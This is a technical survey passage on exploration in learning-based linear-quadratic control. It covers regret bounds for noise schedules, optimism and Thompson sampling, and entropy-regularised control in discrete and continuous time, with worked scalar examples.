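Chen and Guo introduced decaying dither in 1986, according to the history in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025). Later work used regret to study how quickly it brings the average cost to its optimum. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári obtained regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but their method repeatedly solves an optimisation problem that has no known efficient algorithm.

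In 2018, Dean and co-workers added Gaussian noise to a controller designed to be robust against model errors. The method was easy to compute, but its regret bound was of order T^(2/3). Mania and colleagues attribute this rate to Dean's bound on the excess cost, which was proportional to the estimation error. With noise of standard deviation s, that error is about 1/(s√T) after T steps, so the regret was about √T/s + Ts², where the second term is the cost of the noise itself. The two terms balance when s² falls as T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). If the excess cost is instead proportional to the square of the error, the sum becomes 1/s² + Ts², and the terms balance when s² falls as T^(−1/2), which gives regret of order √T. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and co-workers with first noticing that certainty equivalence with noise achieves this.

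The robust controller still has an advantage at the start, because its stability guarantee tolerates larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters while the model is uncertain and that plain certainty equivalence performs better once the estimates are good.

### Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm

The algorithm of Simchowitz and Foster handles the transition from bad estimates to good ones explicitly. It works as follows.

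1. The agent starts with a gain K₀ that is known to stabilise the system but may be far from optimal. In the scalar example, any number between −2 and 0 would do. It plays K₀x plus noise of variance 1.
2. Time runs in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, the agent estimates A and B by least squares, using only the data from the previous epoch.
3. Until the estimate is good enough, the agent runs a safety check. It computes a confidence bound on the error from the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, and compares it with a threshold that depends on the Riccati matrix of the estimated system. If the check fails, the agent plays K₀ with unit noise for another epoch.
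4. Once the check succeeds, the certainty-equivalent gain provably stabilises the true system. The agent records a ball around its estimate and, from then on, replaces any estimate outside the ball by the nearest point in it. A later unlucky estimate therefore can't produce a dangerous gain.
5. In every later epoch, the agent computes the certainty-equivalent gain and adds Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to 1/√τ, where τ is the length of the epoch. It keeps both fixed until the next epoch.

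Suppose there are n state variables and d action variables. In an epoch of length τ, the noise adds about d s²τ to the regret, and errors in the hidden directions add about nd/s². The two terms are equal when s² = √(n/τ), and the sum over epochs is then of order √(d²nT), which Simchowitz and Foster write as √(d_u² d_x T). Errors in the other directions add only n² log T. The guarantee holds with high probability for every system that some linear rule can stabilise. The earlier bound of Mania and colleagues was of order √((n + d)³T) and also required the system to be controllable, meaning that the agent can steer it from any state to any other. The improvement is largest when a system has many state variables and few action variables.

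The proof relies on the doubling epochs, but they waste data. In the scalar example, with the best constant, they give a regret of about 3.84√T, twice that of an agent that uses all its past data at every step. Wang and Janson also found in simulation that updating at every step lowers the regret.

The safety check is a larger obstacle. In the scalar example, the confidence bound on the error has to fall below about 0.0006, which takes several billion steps with the logarithmic factors in the algorithm. The theorem describes behaviour at very long horizons, and anyone who uses such an algorithm will set the threshold by hand. Vignola and colleagues, whose method has a comparable starting phase, found their theoretical constants too conservative and fixed the phase at 2,000 steps in their experiment.

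Later work extends the t^(−1/2) rule to other settings or removes some of its assumptions:

- Agents that see the state only through noisy measurements can use the same rule. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Additive Exploration* (2023) sets the variance in each epoch to a constant divided by the square root of the epoch's length, and its authors prove a regret of order √T up to logarithms.
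- In continuous time, Szpruch and colleagues obtain √N over N episodes, also up to a logarithm.
- The need for K₀ is awkward, since finding a stabilising gain for an unknown system is itself a learning problem. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* notes that earlier methods need either such a gain or extremely small initial errors, and avoids both by adjusting the controller directly instead of deriving it from an estimated model.
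- *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies an agent that must keep the state within limits. Near a limit, the agent replaces the linear rule by a safe action, so the action is no longer a fixed multiple of the state. Its estimation error falls as fast as 1/√t, up to logarithms. The regret bound is still of order √T, partly because enforcing the limits under uncertainty has its own cost.

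### Why no algorithm does better

Some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only as a power of log T. The excess cost in the example, 2.618(u − Kx)², is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. Strong convexity leads to logarithmic regret in many online learning problems, because the error variance after t steps is about 1/t, the loss is proportional to that variance, and the sum of 1/t over T steps is about log T.

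This argument fails here because collecting the data adds to the agent's loss. Along the hidden family, the error variance is 1/S instead of 1/t, and each unit of S adds 2.618 to the loss. Take two systems with the same a + bK whose values of b differ by Δ. To tell them apart, the agent needs S of about 1/Δ², which adds a loss of about 2.618/Δ². Otherwise, it uses the wrong gain on one of them and loses about 0.171Δ²T. In the worst case, Δ makes these two losses equal. For T = 10,000, this Δ is about 0.2 and each loss is about 67. For general T, both losses are of order √T.

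The proof by Simchowitz and Foster does this in all nd hidden directions at once. To tell apart neighbouring systems whose hidden entries differ by ε, an agent has to deviate from the action Kx by a total squared amount of about d/ε². If it deviates less, it loses about ndε²T on one of them. At ε² = 1/√(nT), both quantities are d√(nT), the same order as the upper bound. Simchowitz and Foster compare the problem with bandit optimisation, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Shamir showed in 2013 that regret in bandit optimisation is also of order √T, even for strongly convex quadratic losses. If the agent knows the dynamics and only the costs change, logarithmic regret is possible.

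The two bounds scale the same way with T, n and d but have different constants. In the scalar example, the system-dependent factor is about 14 in the upper bound and about 0.008 in the lower bound, excluding universal constants. Simchowitz and Foster leave open whether closing the gap needs a better algorithm or only a better proof.

### When logarithmic regret is possible

The √T bound requires a hidden direction that changes the optimal gain. Without one, the agent needs little or no noise, and the curvature of the cost leads to logarithmic regret.

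Prior knowledge can remove the hidden direction. If the agent in the example knows b, only the error in a + bK remains, and the regret is about 1.8 ln T, or 17 at T = 10,000. If it knows a, the regret is about 0.52 ln T. In 2020, Cassel and colleagues proved regret bounds of order log² T for both cases, and Jedra and Proutiere later improved them to log T. The results for a known A assume that the gain has full row rank.

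A false belief does more harm the longer the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent is wrongly certain that b = 0.9. It settles on a gain of −0.593 and loses about 0.0019 per step for as long as it runs. Over 10,000 steps it loses 19, a tenth of what it would lose by exploring. Over a million steps it loses about 1,900, as much as it would by exploring from scratch.

The cost function can also make the hidden direction harmless. If the cost in the example ignores control effort (R = 0), the best rule cancels the whole deviation, so the gain is −a/b = −1. Under this gain, the hidden family is the set of systems with a = b = 1 + δ, and all of them have the same optimal gain, −1. The agent can therefore act optimally without ever learning a or b separately.

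Vignola and colleagues develop this case for larger systems. Their agent first plays a safe gain with noise, for a warm-up whose length is proportional to log T. It then uses certainty equivalence without noise, and returns permanently to the safe gain if the state or the computed gain becomes too large. One bad estimate could ruin the whole run, so the probability of failure must shrink as T grows, which requires a longer warm-up. The expected regret is of order log² T.

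They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, over 700,000 steps and 100 random seeds. One learner knew the direction in which the force on the cart changes the state, but not how strongly. This direction follows from the length of the pole. That learner's regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound, while the regret of a learner without this knowledge grew visibly faster.

An earlier simulation by Colin and colleagues suggests some caution about leaving out added noise. It used minimum variance control, which also does not penalise effort. Lai and Wei had shown that logarithmic regret needs no added excitation in that setting. Over 100,000 steps, the agent without extra excitation did better when the system's own noise was small. When the system's noise was larger, an initial pulse was better, and some runs without one had sudden peaks in cost. Colin and colleagues warn that relying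 on the system's own noise is risky for an agent that gets only one run.

Liu's boundary between logarithmic and square-root regret applies to systems within a distance of order T^(−1/4) from the known reference. At that distance, an agent that always uses the reference gain has regret of order T × (T^(−1/4))² = √T. If the optimal gain varies in a hidden direction, learning can't improve on that order. In a third case, the optimal gain doesn't vary with the parameters to first order, and the regret stays bounded. Liu's algorithm for the logarithmic case estimates only the visible part of the system and doesn't need to know T or the distribution of the disturbance.

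A logarithmic bound can be of little use near the boundary. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of two-dimensional systems, indexed by θ, where the hidden direction is a problem only at θ = 0. Logarithmic regret is possible at every other θ, but the constant multiplying the logarithm grows as θ approaches zero. For a given T, some θ of order T^(−1/4) still gives regret of order √T. This result is mainly about rates, since with R = 0 the lower bound is 0.00036√T − 2.4, which is positive only after about 44 million steps.

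### Choosing a model instead of perturbing the action

With exploration noise, the agent plays the optimal gain for its best estimate of the system and adds random noise to the action. With optimism or Thompson sampling, it picks a system other than its best estimate and plays the optimal gain for that system, without adding noise.

An optimistic agent picks, among all the systems that its data allow, the one with the lowest optimal cost. Suppose it has played K = −0.618 long enough to know that a + bK = 0.382, while b could still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The gain −0.618 has a cost of 1.618 on all the systems that remain possible, but it is optimal only for the true one, so the true system has the highest optimal cost among them. Campi and Kumar's penalty on estimates with a high optimal cost relies on the same fact. The optimistic agent picks the system with b = 0.5 and a = 0.691,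 which has the lowest optimal cost, 1.528, and plays the optimal gain for that system, −0.382. If the agent were right, the closed-loop coefficient would be 0.5, but the measured value is 0.618. After about 400 steps, the difference is three standard errors, and the agent drops this system and picks another. Those steps add about 94 to the regret.

The optimistic choice is hard to compute because the optimal cost is not a convex function on the set of plausible systems, although the set itself is simple. Cohen and co-workers found an efficient relaxation in 2019, but their regret bound grows much faster with the state dimension than the bound for Gaussian noise. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, 2026) instead change the cost function to give the agent a bonus for visiting states and actions where its model is uncertain. The result is typically an ordinary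 linear-quadratic problem, which the agent can solve with standard methods, and the regret is of order √T. They compared their method with other recent algorithms on models of an aircraft's pitch control and an unmanned aerial vehicle.

Thompson sampling draws a system at random from the posterior distribution, which describes what the agent believes after seeing the data. In the scalar example, the draw of b has variance 1/S around the estimate, and the gain shifts by 0.236 times the draw's deviation from that estimate. The action therefore differs from the baseline by a random amount whose mean square is 0.236² × 1.171/S ≈ 0.065/S. This is the noise variance at which 2.618 s² equals 0.171/S. If the agent makes a fresh draw at every step, S grows as 0.36√t, as it does under the schedule with c = 0.18, and the leading-order regret is again 1.89√T. The agent reaches this balance without knowing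 c, because its own uncertainty sets the size of the perturbation. Like the earlier calculations, this one ignores the early steps.

The published guarantees are less complete than this calculation might suggest. In 2017 Abeille and Lazaric proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3), and in 2018 they proved √T for systems with a scalar state and an agent that updates at every step. Ouyang and co-workers proved √T in 2017 for regret averaged over a prior distribution of systems. Simchowitz and Foster write that Thompson sampling is not computationally efficient for this problem, while Colin and colleagues list its low computational requirements among its attractions. Simchowitz and Foster probably mean the algorithms in the proofs, which have to reject draws that might destabilise the system, and Colin and colleagues the simpler versions that people run in practice.

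Neither method can improve on the order of √T when both A and B are unknown, since the lower bound applies to every algorithm, but they can improve the constant or the choice of noise level. Simchowitz and Foster point out that Gaussian noise does worse in other settings. In problems with finitely many states, undirected random exploration can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the horizon, and in bandit problems its regret grows faster with T than that of better methods. Simchowitz and Foster leave open whether linear-quadratic control is a special case or one of a wider class of problems in which simple noise is enough.

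## Entropy regularisation in discrete time

The 0.18/√t schedule comes from a calculation made outside the control problem. Inside the problem noise only adds cost, so an agent that simply minimised the cost would set the noise to zero. Entropy regularisation changes the objective so that some noise is optimal. At each step the agent now pays

c(x,u) + τ ln π(u|x).

Here c(x,u) = x'Qx + u'Ru is the ordinary cost and π(u|x) is the density of the agent's policy. The temperature τ is a positive number in the same units as the cost. The agent minimises the expected cost minus τ times the entropy of its policy, so a deterministic policy, whose entropy is minus infinity, can't be optimal.

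### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(x) be the lowest total that any policy can achieve from state x, with a discount factor γ < 1 on each later step to keep the total finite. The cost-to-go of an action is the cost of taking it now and behaving optimally afterwards:

Q(x,u) = c(x,u) + γ E[V(x(t+1)) | x, u].

(The state weight Q is a matrix, while the cost-to-go Q(x,u) always appears with its arguments.) In an ordinary control problem, V(x) is the minimum of Q(x,u) over actions. Here the agent chooses a whole density ρ over actions:

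V(x) = min over ρ of ∫ ρ(u) [Q(x,u) + τ ln ρ(u)] du.

To solve this, define the density p(u) = exp(−Q(x,u)/τ)/Z(x), where Z(x) = ∫ exp(−Q(x,u)/τ) du makes it integrate to one. Taking logarithms gives Q(x,u) = −τ ln p(u) − τ ln Z(x). Substituting this into the integral gives

∫ ρ (Q + τ ln ρ) du = −τ ln Z(x) + τ ∫ ρ ln(ρ/p) du.

The last integral is the relative entropy of ρ from p, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = p. The best density is therefore p itself, which gives

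π(u|x) = exp(−Q(x,u)/τ) / Z(x)

V(x) = −τ ln ∫ exp(−Q(x,u)/τ) du.

The second line is the soft Bellman equation. The policy in the first line goes by the names Boltzmann, Gibbs and softmax.

The word "soft" refers to the logarithm of the integral, which is a smoothed minimum. Suppose there are two actions with costs-to-go of 1 and 2. At τ = 1 the agent chooses the lower-cost action 73% of the time, and the soft minimum is 0.687, which is less than 1 because the objective also rewards entropy. At τ = 0.1 it chooses that action 99.995% of the time, and the soft minimum is almost exactly 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the smoothed optimum becomes the hard one as the temperature goes to zero. For finitely many actions, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that each pass through the soft Bellman equation multiplies the largest error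 in V by at most γ, so repeated substitution converges to the solution from any starting guess.

### The linear-quadratic solution

The scalar example counts the average cost per step, with no discount. The same argument works there with γ = 1 if V(x) measures the extra cost of starting from x. Try V(x) = x'Px, with the old Riccati matrix P, and write M for R + B'PB. Completing the square gives

Q(x,u) = x'Px + (u − Kx)'M(u − Kx) + constant,

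which is the earlier formula for the price of missing the best action, with M in place of 2.618. The exponent of the best density is therefore −(u − Kx)'M(u − Kx)/τ. Matching this to the Gaussian exponent −½(u − μ)'Σ⁻¹(u − μ) gives

π(·|x) = N(Kx, (τ/2)(R + B'PB)⁻¹).

The integral of exp(−(u − Kx)'M(u − Kx)/τ) over u is the same for every x, so the soft minimum adds only a constant to x'Px. The guess is therefore consistent, and the entropy bonus does not change P or K.

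Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove the discounted version, in which γB'PB replaces B'PB. Their theorem compares the Gaussian policy with every stationary random policy that has a density and does not let the state grow too fast. The system's disturbance need not be Gaussian. The policy is Gaussian because the cost-to-go is quadratic in the action, whatever the shape of the shocks. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Optimal Density Control of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Schrödinger Bridges*, derive the finite-horizon version and describe it as the usual linear-quadratic controller with independent Gaussian noise added. (They put a factor ½ on the quadratic cost, so their covariance has no ½.)

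In the scalar example M = 2.618, so the noise variance is τ/5.236 = 0.191τ.

| Temperature τ | Noise variance | Standard deviation | Average cost | Entropy | Cost minus τ × entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.044 | 1.623 | −1.711 | 1.640 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.138 | 1.668 | −0.560 | 1.724 |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.437 | 2.118 | 0.591 | 1.527 |

The last column is a poor measure of performance. At τ = 1 its value is below 1.618, the lowest average cost any policy can achieve, but the agent's actual average cost is 2.118.

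Exploration noise adds Tr(MΣ) to the expected cost per step. With Σ = (τ/2)M⁻¹, this equals dτ/2 for d action dimensions. It doesn't depend on A, B, Q or R, because the agent adds proportionately less noise where deviations raise the cost more.

Zhu and colleagues also give the exact price of any other policy. In the regularised objective, a policy loses τ times its relative entropy from the optimal one, summed over the states that it visits. For a Gaussian policy with gain K̂ and variance s² in the scalar example, the loss per step is

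2.618 (K̂ − K)² x² + (τ/2)(r − 1 − ln r),

where r is s² divided by the optimal 0.191τ. The first term is the price of a wrong gain from the previous section, and τ doesn't appear in it. The second term is 0.15τ if the variance is twice the optimal value and 0.10τ if it is half. It grows without bound as r goes to zero. Training with the bonus therefore pushes the noise towards 0.191τ, and not towards zero as in Han and Yang's problem.

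### Translating noise into temperature

Conversely, adding Gaussian noise to the optimal baseline action gives the entropy-regularised optimum whenever the noise covariance Σ is proportional to M⁻¹. The corresponding temperature is τ = (2/d) Tr(MΣ). In the example, τ = 5.236 s², so the schedule s² = 0.1807/√t corresponds to a temperature of about 0.95/√t, which is 0.095 at step 100 and 0.0095 at step 10,000.

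When an agent solves the regularised problem for an estimated system, errors in the estimate affect the noise variance as well as the gain. If it estimates b = 0.8 when the true value is 1, it computes M = 2.18 instead of 2.618. Its noise variance is then 0.229τ, a fifth too large, because it underestimates how far its perturbations move the state.

With several actions, isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, matches the entropy-regularised optimum only if M = R + B'PB is a multiple of the identity. This condition fails, for example, when an agent controls two separate copies of the scalar system and the effort penalty is ten times as large in the second (R = 10). The second system then has P = 3.70 and M = 13.7, so the entropy-regularised variances are 0.191τ in the first system and 0.036τ in the second. The control cost added by isotropic noise with the same total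 entropy would be 36% higher.

That comparison favours the shaped noise, but only if the agent needs entropy. Repeating the previous section's calculation for the second system gives a best schedule of 0.20/√t, slightly more noise than the 0.18/√t for the first, assuming the agent knows that the systems don't interact. A perturbation increases the loss about five times as much in the second system as in the first, but an error in b increases it nearly seven times as much. The best temperature would be 0.95/√t for the first system and 5.6/√t for the second, so no single temperature gives both schedules.

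### Spread is not information

A policy's entropy depends only on its density, so the entropy bonus doesn't account for what the agent has learned. In linear-quadratic control this does little harm at first, because any spread in the actions helps to identify b, but the bonus doesn't fall as the estimate improves. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) points out that the soft-optimal policy is random at every positive temperature. An agent with a fixed τ therefore never stops exploring. At τ = 0.1, its noise adds 0.05 to the regret at each step. Over 10,000 steps that comes to 500, compared with a total regret of 189 for the decaying schedule, and over a million steps it comes to 50,000, compared with 1,891. The noise would add the same 0.05 per step for an agent that knew b from the start and had no need to explore.

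In other problems, the entropy bonus can also fail to produce the needed exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example with N actions and one unknown. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions earn slightly less than 1. Trying action 2 once reveals its reward and incurs a regret of at most 3.

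If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward of action 2 is zero, and a soft policy that works from expected rewards ranks it last. With N = 100 and τ = 1, the agent tries it about once in 270 episodes. Lowering the temperature τ to 0.1 reduces this to about once in two million. A Thompson sampler tries it with probability one half in each episode until it knows the answer. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute the failure to the soft policy ignoring epistemic uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about the system itself. They add that such methods perform well on problems where exploration isn't the bottleneck. *EUBRL* (2025) includes epistemic uncertainty in the objective through an intrinsic reward that is large where the agent is uncertain and gives way to the ordinary reward as the agent becomes confident.

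### Costs that are not quadratic, and policies that are not best

The Gaussian form depends on the cost-to-go being quadratic in the action. *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Switching Stochastic Control* (2026) gives the corresponding conditions for continuous time. The function being maximised must be a concave quadratic in the action, and the action must be unconstrained. The paper also studies other classes of distribution.

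The soft policy is not always Gaussian. If Q(x,u) is |u − m|, it is a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at m and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its variance is 2τ², so halving the temperature divides the variance by four, instead of by two as in the Gaussian case. If Q(x,u) has two equally good minima, as when a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, the soft policy has two peaks. A Gaussian has only one peak, and if it were centred between the two minima it would steer the vehicle at the obstacle.

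In some problems, the bonus can also change which actions the agent prefers on average. This doesn't happen in the linear-quadratic problem, because the optimal noise has the same entropy in every state. After training, the agent can drop the noise and play the mean, which is exactly the best deterministic rule. In other problems, the optimal noise can have more entropy in some states than in others. Q(x,u) includes future entropy, so the agent may steer towards the states with more entropy even if they are worse for the original objective.

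Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give a small example of this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state it picks again, and it earns 1 if the second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state it earns −1 whatever it does. The best policy is to pick a negative number and then one within 0.1 of zero, which earns 1.

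At τ = 1 the soft value of the good state (in rewards, so higher is better) is about ln 0.2 + 1 = −0.61, because the agent must stay within a tenth of the range to avoid the penalty. The bad state allows the full range, so its soft value is higher, about ln 2 − 1 = −0.31. The soft-optimal policy therefore puts about 58% of its probability on the wrong half. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, its Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, their comparison algorithm without the maximum-entropy objective, found the right half.

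The wrong answer is the true optimum of the regularised objective, so more training doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any decision problem with continuous actions and any state in it, they can add new states that leave the unregularised optimal policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularised policy at that state any distribution they choose. These problems are artificial, but they report a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a quadrotor along a path under simplified dynamics but failed under realistic ones, where PPO succeeded. Tasks of this kind have critical moments when only a narrow range of actions works.

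Lowering the temperature reduces the problem. In the two-state example, the preference switches to the correct half below τ ≈ 0.87. *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control* (Pham, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) bounds the value lost to regularisation by a constant times τ|ln τ| for a class of continuous-time problems. The bound approaches zero as the temperature does, but the constant depends on the problem, so a temperature that is harmless in one task may be far too high in another.

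### Penalising change from a previous policy

Another common form of regularisation replaces the entropy bonus by a penalty on the relative entropy between the new policy and a reference policy π₀. The agent then minimises the expected value of c(x,u) + τ ln(π(u|x)/π₀(u|x)). The variational argument goes through as before, and the optimum, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes it for rewards, is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the cost-to-go:

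π(u|x) ∝ π₀(u|x) exp(−Q(x,u)/τ).

If π₀ is uniform over a bounded set of actions, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus, up to a constant. Often π₀ is the agent's previous policy, so the penalty keeps each update small.

When π₀ is Gaussian and the cost-to-go is quadratic, the new policy is also Gaussian, and its precision (inverse variance) is the old precision plus 2M/τ. In the example at x = 2, the best action is −1.236. If the previous policy was N(−1, 0.04), the agent computes Q from the plain costs, and τ = 0.1, then the old precision is 25 and the cost adds 52.4. The new variance is therefore 0.013, and the mean moves about two thirds of the way to the best action, to −1.16. With τ = 1, the mean moves only to −1.04. A higher temperature makes the step smaller here, whereas with the entropy bonus it increases the noise.

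The precision also accumulates from one update to the next. After k updates with a constant weight, the variance is about 0.191τ/k, so the noise shrinks without an explicit schedule. If the agent updates at every step, a decay of 1/t is slightly too fast for its estimates to converge (see the section on learning from perturbations). A weight that grows as √k restores the t^(−1/2) rate. Szpruch and colleagues analyse both forms for repeated episodes of a continuous-time linear-quadratic problem, where both give Gaussian policies.

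### Origins in probabilistic inference

The method grew out of attempts to treat control as probabilistic inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) traces the idea through several literatures that used different names for it, including Todorov's work on the duality between control and estimation (2008), Toussaint's on stochastic optimal control (2009), Ziebart's on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010) and Kappen's on control with a relative-entropy cost. For the discrete-time objective with an explicit entropy term, Wang et al. cite Ziebart et al. (2008), Fox et al. (2016) and Nachum et al. (2017). Haarnoja et al. (2017, 2018) built deep-learning algorithms on this objective.

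Levine's derivation adds to each step a binary variable that equals 1 with probability exp(−c(x,u)), or exp(−c(x,u)/τ) with a temperature τ. It then computes the distribution over actions given that all these variables equal 1. If the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution is exactly the soft-optimal policy.

When there are random disturbances, exact inference makes the agent too optimistic, because conditioning on success makes lucky shocks more likely as well as good actions. In the scalar example at τ = 0.1, exact inference gives a gain of −0.046 instead of −0.618, since the agent expects the shocks to bring the state back by themselves. With that gain, the average cost is about 11.3, not counting action noise. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking and removes it by holding the dynamics fixed and inferring only the actions. This restores the ordinary expectation over the next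 state, and with it the soft Bellman equation.

### How fast algorithms find the optimum

*Fast Policy Learning for Linear-Quadratic Control with Entropy Regularization* (Guo, Li and Xu, 2023) studies an algorithm that repeatedly computes Q(x,u) for its current policy and replaces that policy with the density proportional to exp(−Q(x,u)/τ). In the example, the algorithm starts from a gain of −0.2 and produces gains of −0.743, −0.624 and −0.61805, against an optimum of −0.61803. The corresponding variances are 0.129τ, 0.188τ and 0.191τ. Guo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, and faster near the optimum. Their other method takes gradient steps on K and Σ, and its error also shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

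*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Diaz, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends the gradient method to systems with one state variable and random shocks that scale with the state and the action. It also proves convergence for a version that estimates its gradients from sampled costs, without knowing the system. The optimal policy is still Gaussian, but with less noise. If the scalar example also had a shock of standard deviation |u|, the variance would fall from 0.191τ to 0.086τ, because each perturbation would also make the next state more random.

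In general theories of convergence, the guaranteed rates can deteriorate exponentially in 1/τ as the temperature τ falls. Zhu and colleagues show that this does not happen in the linear-quadratic problem for a continuous version of gradient descent that moves probability around in the action space. Its guaranteed rate tends to a positive limit as τ goes to zero. The natural gradient, a standard alternative, multiplies the change in the gain by the current noise covariance, so it updates the gain slowly in any direction where the policy has little noise.

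In the method of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, neither τ nor the noise enters the equation for the gain K, so the bonus does not speed up the search for it. Guo and colleagues cite results in which regularisation does speed up convergence, for problems with finitely many states and actions. For linear-quadratic control, the proofs with exact updates assume that the agent can evaluate each policy perfectly.

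## Entropy regularisation in continuous time

The discrete-time policy N(Kx, (τ/2)(R + B'PB)⁻¹) assumes a fixed time step. A trading program or a self-driving car can change its action many times a second, and the formula doesn't show what happens to the noise as the steps get shorter. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2020) worked out the limit in *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, the published version of the 2018 paper mentioned in the background section. An agent in discrete time draws one random action per step, but continuous time has no steps, so they needed a state equation for an agent that randomises all the time.

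### From repeated trials to an averaged equation

Start with dx = b(x,u) dt + σ(x,u) dW, and imagine N separate copies of the system, all in state x. In copy i the agent draws its own action u_i from the policy π(·|x) and holds it for a short time Δt. The state of that copy changes by about

Δx_i = b(x,u_i) Δt + σ(x,u_i) ΔW_i,

where the shock ΔW_i has mean zero and variance Δt and is independent of u_i. As N grows, the law of large numbers gives two limits:

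- the average of Δx_i tends to Δt ∫ b(x,u) π(u|x) du
- the average of (Δx_i)² tends to Δt ∫ σ²(x,u) π(u|x) du, apart from terms of order Δt²

The shocks disappear from the first average because their mean is zero. They stay in the second because a squared shock averages Δt. Per unit of time, these two limits are the drift and the squared volatility of a diffusion, and Wang and colleagues take that diffusion as the exploratory dynamics:

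dX = b̃(X,π) dt + σ̃(X,π) dW, with b̃ = ∫ b π du and σ̃ = √(∫ σ² π du).

The cost rate averages over π in the same way as the drift.

The volatility has to be the square root of the average of σ², not the average of σ. Suppose σ(x,u) = u and the agent picks +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of σ is zero, but the state receives a shock of variance Δt in every trial. The square root of the average of σ² is 1, which gives the correct variance.

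For linear dynamics with drift Ax + Bu and volatility Cx + Du, a policy with mean μ and variance s² gives

dX = (AX + Bμ) dt + √((CX + Dμ)² + D²s²) dW.

The variance s² appears only next to D, so if the action has no effect on volatility, two agents with the same mean action but different amounts of noise have the same exploratory dynamics. In one unit of time an agent makes 1/Δt independent draws, each of which moves the state by Bε Δt. Together they add a variance of B²s²Δt, which vanishes as Δt shrinks. The next section covers how closely an agent with finitely many draws follows this equation.

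Control theorists had arrived at the same equation in the 1980s, when they introduced relaxed controls to prove that an optimal control exists, since allowing mixtures of actions fills the gaps in the set of possible controls. Relaxation alone gives the agent no reason to randomise, so the spread of its policy comes from the entropy term. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* that if a single action minimises the unregularised objective, a policy that always plays that action does as well as any distribution.

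### The exploratory Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

With the bonus, the agent minimises the expected value of

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [ ∫ c(X,u) π(u|X) du + τ ∫ π(u|X) ln π(u|X) du ] dt.

Here ρ > 0 is a discount rate. The cost c and the bonus are now rates, so the temperature τ is measured in cost per unit of time.

Let v(x) be the lowest achievable value from state x. Over a short time Δt the agent pays the bracket times Δt and then faces v at the new state, discounted by about 1 − ρΔt. The expected change in v along the exploratory dynamics is (b̃v' + ½σ̃²v'')Δt, where v' and v'' are the first and second derivatives. Subtracting v(x) from both sides and dividing by Δt leaves

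ρv(x) = min over π of ∫ [H(x,u) + τ ln π(u|x)] π(u|x) du,

H(x,u) = c(x,u) + b(x,u) v'(x) + ½σ²(x,u) v''(x).

The function H is the Hamiltonian. It adds the cost rate of an action to the rate at which that action changes the expected future cost. Because the exploratory dynamics average σ² and not σ, the right-hand side is an average of H over actions plus the entropy term. The minimisation is then the one behind the soft Bellman equation, with H in place of Q(x,u), and the same relative-entropy argument solves it:

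π(u|x) = exp(−H(x,u)/τ) / ∫ exp(−H(x,a)/τ) da

ρv(x) = −τ ln ∫ exp(−H(x,u)/τ) du.

The first line is again a Gibbs policy. The second is the exploratory Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of an integral replaces the minimum over actions in the classical equation.

### The linear-quadratic solution

Let the cost rate be Qx² + Ru², and try v(x) = Px² plus a constant, so that v' = 2Px and v'' = 2P. The part of H that depends on the action is

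(R + D²P) u² + 2(B + CD)P x u.

Completing the square gives the optimal policy

N(Kx, τ/(2(R + D²P))), with K = −(B + CD)P/(R + D²P).

Substituting it back and matching the coefficients of x² gives the equation for P:

ρP = Q + (2A + C²)P − (B + CD)²P²/(R + D²P).

Wang and colleagues state the result for rewards, with factors of ½ on the quadratic terms. They prove that the policy is optimal when ρ exceeds 2A + C², the rate at which the mean square of the state would grow if the agent did nothing. With several actions and several shocks, the covariance is (τ/2)(R + Σⱼ Dⱼ'PDⱼ)⁻¹, where the sum has one term for each shock.

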